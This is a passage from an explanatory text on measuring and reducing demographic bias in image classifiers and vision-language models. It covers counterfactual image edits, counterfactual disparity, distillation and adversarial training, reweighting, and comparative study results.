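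8% − e ≤ c ≤ 8% + e

If the side effects of the real edit are as disruptive as the placebo, e is 5% and c is between 3% and 13%. Subtraction gives only the lower limit. Under this assumption, the auditor can conclude that the classifier reacts to sex, as the edit defines it, on at least 3% of these photographs.

The assumption is strong, because turning a woman into a man usually requires a larger change than redrawing her as a woman. If the side effects of the real edit flip 7% of predictions, the lower limit falls to 1%. If they flip 8%, it falls to zero, and the side effects could explain the whole result.

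The number of photographs matters too. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 photographs flip with both edits, 50 only with the real edit and 20 only with the placebo. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same rates on 230 photographs, the size of CelebA-CF, the margin is about 3.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

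A placebo also misses side effects that appear only when the attribute changes. InstructPix2Pix removed make-up when it turned women into men, but it might leave make-up in place when redrawing a woman as a woman. The auditor can test this with a second placebo that removes the make-up and keeps the sex. If removing make-up alone flips 6% of predictions, make-up could account for most of the 8%.

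## Using edited pairs to test and train a classifier

The auditor runs the classifier on both images of each accepted pair and calculates the counterfactual disparity (CD), the share of pairs on which the classifier's prediction changes.

The margin of error uses the same formula as for Themis, the program that toggles columns in a table, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. On the 230 pairs of CelebA-CF, a CD of 10% has a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 6% to 14%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,460 pairs. Since annotators accepted 32% of the CelebA edits, the auditor would have to make and check about 10,800 edits to get that many. The formula is unreliable near zero. If the prediction changes on none of the 230 pairs, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%.

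A low CD doesn't mean the predictions are right. A classifier that labels every photograph "not blond" has a CD of zero. CD also doesn't show which sex the changes favour. It is the same whether 20 changed predictions all favour the male version or ten favour each sex, so the auditor should report the changes in each direction separately.

The choice of starting pictures can also change the result. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) changed skin lightness directly in the pixels to test programs that score how appealing an image is. On computer-generated faces, the scores appeared to depend strongly on skin lightness, with an asymmetry of −0.211. On real photographs, the asymmetry was much smaller and in the opposite direction, at +0.032.

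### Unfair samples

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, built a testing program called DeepFAIT around the same comparison. Let M(x) be the classifier's output for image x, and let T be a transformation that moves a person from one group to another while preserving all other information. An image x is an unfair sample if

M(x) ≠ M(T(x))

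A classifier is individually fair only if editing the sensitive attribute in an image never changes its prediction. Because a single changed prediction breaks this rule, Zhang and colleagues also used a fairness score, the share of test images whose predictions stay the same after the edit, which equals one minus the CD. They altered a trained network in small ways, such as shuffling some of its weights, to produce 40 variants. The variants' accuracy ranged only from 94.0% to 97.3%, but their fairness scores for gender ranged from 64.4% to 89.1%, which is about a threefold difference in CD.

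DeepFAIT uses CycleGAN for T. CycleGAN has two generators, one for each direction between the groups. Training rewards them for producing realistic pictures of the target group, changing little in each picture, and recovering the original when one generator's output is passed through the other. None of these rewards separates the sensitive attribute from whatever else differs between the groups. If women in the training pictures have longer hair, the generator that edits men to look like women can also lengthen their hair, and the other generator can shorten it again.

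The network behind the 40 variants identifies celebrities, so "unfair" may be the wrong word here. If an edit turns an actor into a woman, the picture no longer clearly shows him, and a different answer may be reasonable. The definition fits better when the correct answer shouldn't depend on the attribute, as with smiling.

Zhang and colleagues also used unfair samples to repair classifiers. To generate these samples, DeepFAIT takes a pair with matching predictions and applies the same small pixel changes to both images until the predictions differ. Retraining on a selection of these samples slightly reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

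### Three ways to train on pairs

Developers can also use edited pairs from the start of training. In the formulas below, x is an original image, x′ its edited version, y the true label and N the number of pairs. The classifier's raw scores for an image are f(x). The usual training loss, ℓ(x, y), is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

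The simplest approach adds the edited images to the training data with the labels of their originals:

L = (1 / 2N) × Σ [ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x′, y)]

Here Σ means adding up over all pairs.

A second approach, counterfactual pairing, keeps the usual loss on the originals and adds a penalty for different scores within a pair:

L = (1 / N) × Σ ℓ(x, y) + λ × (1 / N) × Σ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

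Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD) was proposed in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, the study that produced CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. It first trains one classifier, the teacher, in the ordinary way. The teacher's average scores for the two images of a pair become the target t for a second classifier, the student:

t = ½ × [f_teacher(x) + f_teacher(x′)]

D = (1 / 2N) × Σ [‖f(x) − t‖² + ‖f(x′) − t‖²]

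The student's total loss is the usual loss, plus μ × D, plus an optional pair penalty weighted by λ.

Suppose the teacher scores the two images in a pair 2.0 and 1.0, so the target is their average, 1.5. A student that scores them 1.8 and 1.4 has a distillation loss of (0.3² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.05 and a pair penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. A student that scores both images 5.0 has no pair penalty, but its distillation loss is 3.5² = 12.25. The pair penalty depends only on the difference between the student's two scores, whereas distillation also keeps them close to the teacher's average.

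Annotators checked the test pairs but not the training edits. To see how much bad edits matter, Jung and colleagues spoiled some of the training pairs in an artificial dataset, described below. Spoiling 60% of the pairs raised distillation's CD from 2.9% to 3.0%. It raised the equalized-odds gap (DEO) from 7.3 to 14.9 points, still well below the 27.5 points for ordinary training.

### Results on CelebA and LFW

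Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained each one four times from different random starts and averaged the results. They measured CD on the edited pairs, and accuracy and DEO on the original test photographs. For the group-based methods, which equalize results between groups without using edited images, they chose the settings with the lowest DEO, and for all other methods they chose those with the lowest CD. In both cases, they considered only settings that kept at least 98% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

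SenSeI and LASSI are earlier methods for keeping predictions stable when the sensitive attribute varies. LASSI needs more photographs than LFW contains. Accuracy and CD are percentages, and DEO is in percentage points.

| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA CD | CelebA DEO | LFW accuracy | LFW CD | LFW DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 10.3 | 47.1 | 90.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
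| Added edited images | 95.4 | 4.7 | 44.7 | 90.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Pair penalty | 94.1 | 2.5 | 51.0 | 89.8 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| SenSeI | 95.3 | 8.0 | 52.3 | 87.8 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| LASSI | 91.1 | 9.7 | 31.8 | – | – | – |
| Group-based: data balancing (SS) | 95.4 | 9.1 | 43.0 | 90.4 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| Group-based: reweighting (RW) | 95.2 | 5.5 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| Group-based: covariance constraint (COV) | 94.4 | 7.7 | 34.0 | 90.9 | 16.4 | 7.0 |
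| Group-based: feature distillation (MFD) | 94.4 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 90.5 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Group-based: label-bias correction (LBC) | 94.9 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 90.7 | 15.8 | 3.6 |
| CKD without pair penalty | 94.1 | 4.3 | 14.1 | 90.8 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| CKD | 93.1 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 89.3 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on CelebA reached 95.5% accuracy but had a DEO of 47 points. This is possible because CelebA contains few blond men, so a classifier can miss many of them with little effect on its overall accuracy.

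The pair penalty reduced CD by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but did not reduce DEO on either. Jung and colleagues conclude that it made DEO worse, but the evidence for that is weak. On CelebA, DEO rose by 3.9 points, which could be chance because its standard deviation was 5.6 points across the four ordinary runs and 1.7 points across the runs with the penalty. Distillation reduced DEO to 13.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3, a much larger change that could not be chance.

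The pair penalty also made the classifier less accurate than ordinary training did on the edited CelebA images. It was wrong on 24.8% of them, compared with 22.8% for ordinary training and 9.9% for distillation. Its prediction changed between the two images in only 2.5% of pairs, so if the edits preserved hair colour, it must have given the same wrong answer to both images in at least 22% of pairs.

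Distillation lowered accuracy on CelebA by 2.4 points, and its lead over the best group-based method is uncertain. Feature distillation had a DEO of 19.0 points on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 6.4, and the two methods were nearly equal on LFW. Jung and colleagues say the group-based methods had minimal impact on CD, which is true for LFW, but reweighting nearly halved CD on CelebA without using any edited images.

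They also combined the group-based methods with edited images. Each cell below gives CD and then DEO:

| Group-based method | CelebA, added images | CelebA, pair penalty | LFW, added images | LFW, pair penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 5.2 / 40.8 | 2.4 / 38.0 | 15.2 / 6.8 | 6.1 / 4.3 |
| RW | 5.3 / 24.6 | 4.7 / 25.6 | 18.6 / 6.7 | 15.2 / 6.2 |
| COV | 8.1 / 29.0 | 5.4 / 51.6 | 13.7 / 6.8 | 11.9 / 6.5 |
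| MFD | 3.9 / 14.4 | 3.5 / 23.3 | 19.4 / 2.5 | 15.2 / 1.9 |
| LBC | 9.3 / 36.1 | 4.7 / 22.8 | 12.4 / 2.8 | 8.3 / 3.0 |

Label-bias correction with the pair penalty is a reasonable alternative to distillation for a developer who cannot give up much accuracy. Its accuracy was 95.1% on CelebA and 89.9% on LFW, and its CD was close to distillation's on both datasets, though its DEO on CelebA was almost ten points higher.

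### Why a classifier can pass one test and fail the other

The pair penalty discourages a classifier from using only those features that the edit changes. The CelebA-CF edits did not target hair length, so a classifier can give identical answers within every pair and still use hair length, which differs between the men and women in the collection.

Jung and colleagues prove a limit on the gap this can cause. Let G be a feature, such as hair length, that is correlated with the sensitive attribute but not caused by it. Write v for the visible evidence of the true label, here the hair colour, and g for the way G appears in the image. A counterfactually fair classifier ignores the edited attribute, so its prediction depends only on v and g. The theorem states that

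|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(v | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | v, g) − P(Ŷ = y′ | v, g′)|

The sum is over all values of v, and the maximum is over all pairs of values g and g′. The largest value of the left side is the DEO. The right side measures how much the prediction can change when only G changes.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Its sensitivity to hair length is 50 points. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, then it recognises

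- 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of blond women
- 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45% of blond men

The gap is 35 points, within the limit of 50, and a perfect edit of sex that preserves hair length would give a CD of zero. If long hair were equally common in both groups, the gap would disappear even though the classifier still used hair length. The theorem therefore limits the size of the gap but does not predict it.

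In the proof, the two groups' recognition rates are weighted averages of the same two numbers, 90% and 40%, with weights that depend on how common each hair length is in the group. The rates therefore cannot differ by more than 50 percentage points. This limit holds only if the evidence for the true label looks the same in both groups. If blond men in CelebA tend to have darker blond hair than blond women, a classifier could miss more of the men without using hair length, and the gap could exceed 50 points.

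### Editing hair length

To check whether their classifiers used hair length, Jung and colleagues chose 160 photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair colour. They painted rough strokes by hand, in the hair's colour where it should grow and in the background's colour where it should go. A diffusion model then turned the strokes into realistic hair. The table shows how often the new hair length changed the prediction:

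| Training method | Predictions changed by hair length | DEO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 47.1 |
| Pair penalty | 20.4% | 51.0 |
| CKD | 10.9% | 13.2 |

The order fits the theorem, but with 160 photographs, each rate has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, so the evidence for any one difference is limited. Hair length is also an awkward feature to test on a classifier for blond hair, because shortening the hair removes some of the pixels that show its colour, and a prediction might change for that reason.

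Jung and colleagues suggest that sex and hair length are both shortcuts, features that are easy to learn and help to predict the label, and that when training discourages the use of one, the classifier uses the other more. If so, an ordinary classifier would depend less on hair length than one trained with the pair penalty, so they use an ordinary one as the teacher. Using a pair-penalty classifier as the teacher instead raised the student's DEO on CelebA from 13.2 to 34.5 points.

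Hair length is probably not the only such feature. Jung and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict other attributes from the pair-penalty classifier's internal features. These classifiers recognised hats with 73% accuracy, a fringe with 68% and hair length with 65%, but pale skin with only 51%. All four attributes are strongly correlated with sex in CelebA-CF.

The artificial dataset avoids the problem of imperfect edits because a program makes the changes, so the counterfactual version of each picture is known exactly. Jung and colleagues took small pictures of objects and animals and added random noise to some of them to represent the sensitive attribute. They used a change of contrast to represent hair length. When the noise and the contrast change usually occurred together, ordinary training had a CD of 17.9% and a DEO of 27.5 points. The pair penalty lowered CD to 2.1% but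 raised DEO to 33.2 points, while distillation lowered CD to 2.9% and DEO to 7.3 points. Faulty edits alone therefore probably don't explain the pattern on CelebA.

### Are tables different?

Jung and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on tabular data, where they say counterfactual fairness did imply group fairness. Their main source, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023), proves that the two can coincide only for certain causal graphs.

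A counterfactually fair model uses only the part of a person's record that the sensitive attribute does not affect. If nothing in the causal graph makes that part correlate with the attribute, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. If every connection between them runs through the true label, it is equivalent to equalized odds. A third condition makes it equivalent to calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive true label in both groups. Anthis and Veitch give an example of each:

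- Race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. The recorded labels are then wrong more often for one group, and counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity.
- Patients enter a dataset only if they have had laboratory tests, which both illness and higher social status make more likely. Here it amounts to equalized odds.
- A bank has data only on people who became customers, which depends on their finances and their group. Here it amounts to calibration.

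The proofs assume that the attribute has no causes within the graph and that it is related to the true label only through such distortions. To illustrate them, Anthis and Veitch used the Adult census table with an invented attribute. They assigned it by a virtual coin toss and let it alter the race column. They then distorted the data in each of the three ways and trained a counterfactually fair model. These are the sizes of its gaps, in percentage points:

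| Distortion | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection by label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection by other features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

Each distortion brings the matching gap close to zero, but the other two gaps remain. Counterfactual fairness therefore failed most of the group measures on tabular data too. Jung and colleagues write that the experiment shows the conditions would hold on some tabular datasets, but Anthis and Veitch built those conditions into the data.

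*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) argues that the two criteria are not equivalent in general. A counterfactually fair model can violate demographic parity if it uses a feature that correlates with the attribute but isn't caused by it. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, was replying to a 2023 paper by Rosenblatt and Witter, the other work on tables that Jung and colleagues cite.

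The reverse also fails, as a variation on the earlier insurance example shows. In that example, a preference for red cars was X = A + U, and the price X − A was fair because it equalled the driver's aggressiveness U. Suppose instead that each driver has one value of U as a member of the first group and an unrelated value as a member of the second. Average prices in the two groups would still match, but a driver's price would change if their group changed. No experiment could distinguish the two cases, as with structural equations in general.

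Jung and colleagues say the supposed contrast arises because the attribute means different things in tables and images. They argue that sex and race in a table usually record immutable genetic information, which nothing else in the table causes and which causes everything correlated with it. In images, the attribute is a set of visible characteristics that other features can influence. A beard doesn't cause short hair, so hair length can be correlated with the visible attribute without being its effect.

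The distinction is useful, but it depends more on the auditor's definition than on the type of data. In the hiring example, sex caused hair length in the table because the equations made hair length depend on sex. If the table had a column for beards instead of sex, hair length would be correlated with beards but not caused by them, as in the photographs. An auditor who counts hair length as an effect of sex would have the editor change it in the photographs too, and a classifier that relied on hair length would then have a higher CD.

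An attribute that nothing causes can still correlate with features it doesn't cause. The way people are selected for a table can create correlations too, as in the bank example. Images make the problem harder in practice because they contain many more correlated features, few of which are labeled. An auditor who wants to know about group fairness has to measure it separately in either kind of data.

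### Vision-language models

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so the result also depends on the question. Chen and colleagues used their FOCUS images, in which only the face differs between versions, for a set of tests called REFLECT. They tested five models, all since superseded: GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen-3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama-3.2-90B. There were three tasks:

1. Choose between two versions of the same photograph. The model says who probably earns more, who is better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions.
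2. Choose a salary bracket or a level of education for the person in one image.
3. Recommend a salary in dollars from an image, an occupation and a short biography.

For the first task, each of the 48 photographs has ten versions, which form 45 pairs, so each question involves 2,160 comparisons. Chen and colleagues asked every question twice with the images in opposite order, and discarded the comparison if the model refused or changed its choice. This removed 19.2% of comparisons, and refusals accounted for 87% of the removals. The share removed was 13.4% for income, 9.4% for education and 35.0% for the question about asking directions, which they call perceived safety.

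The models tended to choose the male version for income and the female version for safety. A single figure for gender bias would have hidden this reversal. On income, Black women lost most comparisons and White men won most. The next table shows how far, on average, the results between pairs of groups were from an even split. The maximum, 50 points, would mean that one group always won.

| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
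|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4 | 42.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 39.1 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-3-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

A figure of 43 points means that one group typically won 93% of the comparisons. This measures how consistent a preference is, but is a poor guide to its size. If a model predicted that every man earned one dollar more than the matching woman, men would win every time. Forced rankings of identical applications have a related problem, because the model has to give an arbitrary answer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of language models using written job, loan and medical cases, rejects them for this reason.

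The wording of the instructions also matters, because the first task asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgement reflected a stereotype. A model that knows the stereotype and follows the instructions will produce a large gap, but that doesn't establish that it would use the stereotype when screening job applicants.

The other two tasks gave weaker results. In the second, the models tended to put men in higher salary brackets, with the largest gap for GPT-5. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men. But when Chen and colleagues allowed for the small number of photographs, the average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, compared with 11 of 12 in the paired choices. DeepSeek's gaps were small because it nearly always picked the same option,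 just as a classifier that always answers "not blond" has a CD of zero.

The third task comes closest to a real decision. Chen and colleagues combined 80 images with 50 biographies for each occupation, which gave 24,000 cases, and reported results for three models. Across occupations, no model had a statistically significant gender gap, and only Llama had a significant racial gap. Some gaps appeared in single occupations, such as Gemini's gender gaps for cooks and lawyers. The biography probably reduced the influence of the face, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out across occupations.

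The editor may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues remade 120 images with a second editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, and repeated the second task with three models. For GPT-5, the gender gap in salary had the same direction with both editors in every occupation the researchers could compare. For Gemini and Qwen, the direction matched in only half of the occupations, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues consider the broad pattern robust, but the direction of the gap in a single occupation may depend on which editor made the images.

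### Newer models and real faces

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) adapts counterfactual images to models that highlight the part of a picture matching a written description. Its test places four people who differ in one protected attribute in a two-by-two grid and records which of them the model highlights most. It also uses 4,317 real photographs, each showing several people, and changes only the description. The people in a real photograph differ in many ways, but they stay the same across descriptions.

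In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) used 1,505 real faces rather than edited images, to rule out artefacts from image generators. They showed the faces to eight vision-language models, including the newer GPT-5.2-Reasoning, and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they offered "Cannot tell" as an answer wherever a face gives no basis for a judgement, such as whether someone is a nurse or a doctor.

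The rate of unfavourable answers differed between groups by at most 0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.2 points for the worst model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2. These faces differ in more than race, sex and age, so the gaps cannot be attributed to those attributes alone. A small gap can also be large in relative terms. If one group gets an unfavourable answer 0.1% of the time and another 0.3%, the gap is 0.2 points, but the second group's rate is three times as high.

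The models differed far more in how often they guessed. On questions that no one could answer from a face, GPT-5.2 gave an answer other than "Cannot tell" 6.9% of the time, and Llama 99.0%. Llama's rate differed by only 0.7 points between groups, the smallest difference among the eight models.

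## Reducing bias without edited images

Sometimes no edit is good enough to use, and developers have to work with unedited images. Annotators rejected two thirds of the edits made for CelebA-CF. Radiologists cannot check an X-ray edited to change the patient's race, because they can't see race in X-rays. The most obvious way to reduce bias without edits is to hide the attribute from the classifier, much as one would delete the sex column from a table.

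### Covering the person

The simplest way to hide gender is to blur or black out faces, or whole people, before training. The tests on everyday photographs showed that this leaves many gender cues in the background. It can also hide what the classifier is supposed to find, such as the phone in someone's hand.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured both effects on COCO photographs of people. Their classifier's task was to recognise objects, and they tested how much its output revealed about gender:

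1. Train the classifier to recognise objects.
2. Train a second network, the attacker, to guess the person's gender from the classifier's object scores alone. Use equal numbers of men and women, so that random guessing is right half the time.
3. Train another attacker on the true object labels, after flipping enough of them at random to make them as inaccurate as the classifier.
4. Subtract the second attacker's accuracy from the first's.

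Bias amplification is the difference between the two attackers' accuracies. The first attacker was right 70.5% of the time and the second 60.5%, a difference of 9.9 points when calculated from the unrounded accuracies. Part of this difference may arise because the first attacker receives graded scores, while the second receives only yes-or-no labels, which hold less information. Comparing bias amplification between versions of the classifier is therefore safer than relying on a single value.

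Wang and colleagues also removed photographs until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. This left 6,156 of the 22,826 training photographs. The true labels then contained almost no information about gender, but amplification was 10.4 points, slightly higher than before the removal.

"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" (Wang et al., 2019) reports that image classifiers can amplify gender bias even when their training data is balanced by gender, and attributes this to unlabelled features. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A classifier may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, it will then label women as cooking too often.

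The table compares ways of reducing amplification. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of reported objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the classifier finds. The methods in the last three rows use adversarial training, explained below.

| Version | Attacker's accuracy | Bias amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 53.8 |
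| Face blacked out | 69.5% | 9.3 points | 51.8 |
| Person blurred | 68.2% | 8.2 points | 50.3 |
| Person's exact shape blacked out | 65.7% | 6.0 points | 48.7 |
| Rectangle over the person | 64.0% | 5.3 points | 41.8 |
| Balanced photographs | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 42.9 |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 68.5% | 8.0 points | 52.8 |
| Adversarial training on features | 64.9% | 4.6 points | 52.5 |
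| The same, with balanced photographs | 54.9% | 2.5 points | 39.0 |

Covering the face achieved little. Covering the whole person with a rectangle nearly halved amplification, but it cost 12 points of F1.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training leaves the photograph unedited and changes the features the classifier extracts from it. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) presents an early version for fairness and tests it on tables of census and hospital records. One network turns each record into a list of features. As in FairGAN, a second network, here called the adversary or critic, learns to predict the sensitive attribute from those features, and the first learns to make that prediction fail.

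In Wang and colleagues' version for images, the critic c minimises

Σ L_c(c(h), g)

and the classifier p minimises

Σ [L(p(x), y) − λ × L_c(c(h), g)]

Here x is a photograph, h the features the classifier extracts from it, y the true object labels and g the gender label. L measures the classifier's error and L_c the critic's. The minus sign rewards the classifier when the critic is wrong, and λ sets the size of the reward.

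Suppose λ is 0.5, the classifier's own loss is 0.30 and the critic's loss is 0.20. The classifier's total loss is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the classifier changes its features so that the critic can only guess, the critic's loss rises to 0.69. Even if the classifier's own loss rises to 0.50, its total falls to 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. Because training minimizes the total, it favors features that hide gender even though they make object recognition worse.

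Without the first term, the classifier could succeed by producing the same features for every photograph. The two networks also have to stay evenly matched. Edwards and Storkey explain that a critic that is too good gives the first network too little guidance, and one that is too poor gives it misleading guidance. They sometimes paused the critic's training when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%.

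The critic's failure limits how unequal the predictions can be, because any classifier's prediction can serve as a guess about a person's group. If the best possible critic is right with probability b when the groups are equally large, no classifier using the same features can have a demographic parity gap above 2b − 1. At b = 55%, the limit is 10 percentage points. But the critic produced by training may not be the best possible. In the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, a flexible classifier could still recover race after the researchers had subtracted everything a simple classifier could use.

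On COCO, adversarial training on features cut bias amplification by 54% and lowered F1 by 1.2 points. On imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with actions such as cooking, it cut amplification by 68% and lowered F1 by 2.3 points. Covering the person with a rectangle cut amplification on imSitu by only 51% and reduced F1 from 40.1 to 22.8. Wang and colleagues measured how much the outputs reveal about gender but did not test whether the classifier became equally accurate for men and women.

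### What removal takes from the picture

Adversarial training on pixels lets researchers see what it removes. A network produces a mask that darkens parts of the photograph, and training adjusts the mask to hide gender while keeping objects recognisable. When Meister and colleagues trained this version on COCO, only 23.2% of the pixels it removed belonged to people. On average, the mask removed 20.4% of the background. Apart from people, the objects it affected most often were giraffes, trains, elephants, buses and horses, all of which the classifier is supposed to recognise.

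Background makes up 76.8% of the masked area partly because it fills most of a typical photograph. If people fill 15% of the typical picture, the mask removes 20.4% of the other 85%, which is 17.3% of the whole picture. Since that is 76.8% of everything the mask removes, the rest, about 5.2% of the picture, comes from people and is roughly a third of the area they fill. The mask therefore removed people at a higher rate than their surroundings, but most of what the classifier lost was still scenery and objects.

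The same conflict arises when the adversary works on features, although nobody can see what is missing. Suppose ties appear in 30% of men's photographs and 2% of women's. An attacker who sees only the output of a perfect tie detector can guess "man" when there is a tie and "woman" when there isn't. The attacker will be right about 30% of men and 98% of women, or 64% on average. To bring that accuracy down to 50%, the classifier has to miss ties on men or report ties on women who aren't wearing one.

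The basic adversary thus pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier violates when the distribution of true labels differs between groups. If the adversary also receives the true labels, the classifier has to remove from its features only the information about the sensitive attribute that the labels don't already provide. This changes the target to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies.

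Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove gender from such photographs without removing information the task needs, and they recommend methods that account for the groups.

### Weighting the photographs

Group-based training needs a label for the attribute on each training image but no edits. The most common method gives rare combinations more weight. Suppose 1,000 photographs for a blond-hair classifier include only 20 blond men:

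| | Photographs | Weight for equal groups | Weight that keeps the share of blond people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 240 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Other women | 360 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Blond men | 20 | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| Other men | 380 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Each weight in the first set is 250 divided by the size of the group, so every group counts as 250 photographs. Each weight in the second set is the number of people of the group's sex multiplied by the number with the group's hair colour, then divided by 1,000 times the size of the group. Both sets make blond hair equally common among men and women. The first raises its overall share to 50%, and the second keeps it at 26%, as in the original data.

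Without weights, a classifier that misses every blond man has an error rate of only 2%. With the first set of weights, the same mistakes count as 20 × 12.5 = 250 out of 1,000, or 25%, so the classifier can no longer reach a low training error while making them.

But the weights add no information about blond men. If all 20 have short hair, the classifier still learns nothing about blond men with long hair. It may also memorise those 20 pictures, and one wrong label among them counts as 12.5 mistakes.

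Developers can change the sample instead. Oversampling copies photographs from rare groups, which also encourages the model to memorise them. Undersampling discards photographs until every group has 20, leaving 80 of the 1,000. Bias mimicking discards fewer. It can keep all the blond people, who include 12 women for every man, and match that ratio by choosing 360 women and 30 men from the rest. In the 650 photographs that remain, sex carries no information about hair colour.

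Weights can also change during training. GroupDRO increases the weight of the group the classifier currently handles worst. JTT gives more weight to images that a first model misclassified, so it doesn't need group labels on the training images. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests JTT and four other existing methods on retinal scans and chest X-rays.

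### Separate outputs and matched features

Another option is to give the network one output per group. The groups share the layers that extract features, but each output learns only from its own group's photographs, so the output for men cannot learn that blond people are usually women. But it still has to learn what blond hair looks like from the same 20 men.

When a new photograph arrives, the developer has to choose which output to use. Choosing by the person's sex may count as disparate treatment. The developer can avoid choosing by combining the outputs, for instance by adding their scores.

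Another method makes the two groups' features similar by adding a penalty for the distance between them, often the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its simplest form, MMD is the squared distance between the groups' average features. If the averages are (0.2, 0.7) for men and (0.6, 0.4) for women, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Two groups can have the same averages but different spreads, so practical versions compare more than the averages.

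MMD serves the same purpose as an adversary but doesn't require training a second network. In 2015, Edwards and Storkey thought it was unclear when to prefer one over the other. Feature distillation (MFD) combines MMD with a teacher network, moving the student's features for each group towards the teacher's average across groups. It had the lowest DEO of the group-based methods on both CelebA and LFW.

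### Comparing the methods

By 2024 there were dozens of such methods, and their inventors had mostly tested them on different data. Yang and Sun (2024), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, compared 13 of them in four settings, using the same type of network and ten runs each. The tasks were to recognise blond hair in CelebA, gender in a face collection called UTKFace, and objects in CIFAR-10S, an artificial dataset in which colour or greyscale plays the part of the sensitive attribute. These are some of the equalized-odds gaps (DEO), in percentage points:

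| Method | CelebA (sex) | UTKFace (age) | UTKFace (race) | CIFAR-10S (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 4.8 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Oversampling | 43.8 | 75.5 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Reweighting | 18.3 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 13.1 |
| Bias mimicking | 24.7 | 31.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Separate outputs | 20.7 | 81.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Feature distillation | 39.9 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial removal | 49.5 | 86.3 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
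| Altering the input (FAAP) | 52.4 | 73.4 | 16.6 | 8.2 |

No method was best everywhere. Separate outputs had the smallest gap of the 13 methods for race and colour, but one of the largest for age. Yang and Sun judged that bias mimicking offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy.

Methods that try to remove the sensitive attribute performed badly. Adversarial removal had the largest DEO of all 13 methods in three of the four settings, and the lowest accuracy of the six methods that change the training process. FAAP, which hides the attribute by altering each photograph instead of changing the trained classifier, had a large gap in three settings. According to Yang and Sun, this is because proxies for the attribute remain, and hiding the attribute can also hide features the task needs.

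The ranking's 13 entries don't include an ordinarily trained classifier, so readers can't tell which methods helped at all. The results also depend heavily on each method's settings, and the researchers used those recommended by its inventors where they could. Feature distillation had a DEO of 39.9 points in this ranking but 19.0 in the study that produced CelebA-CF, for the same task on the same dataset.

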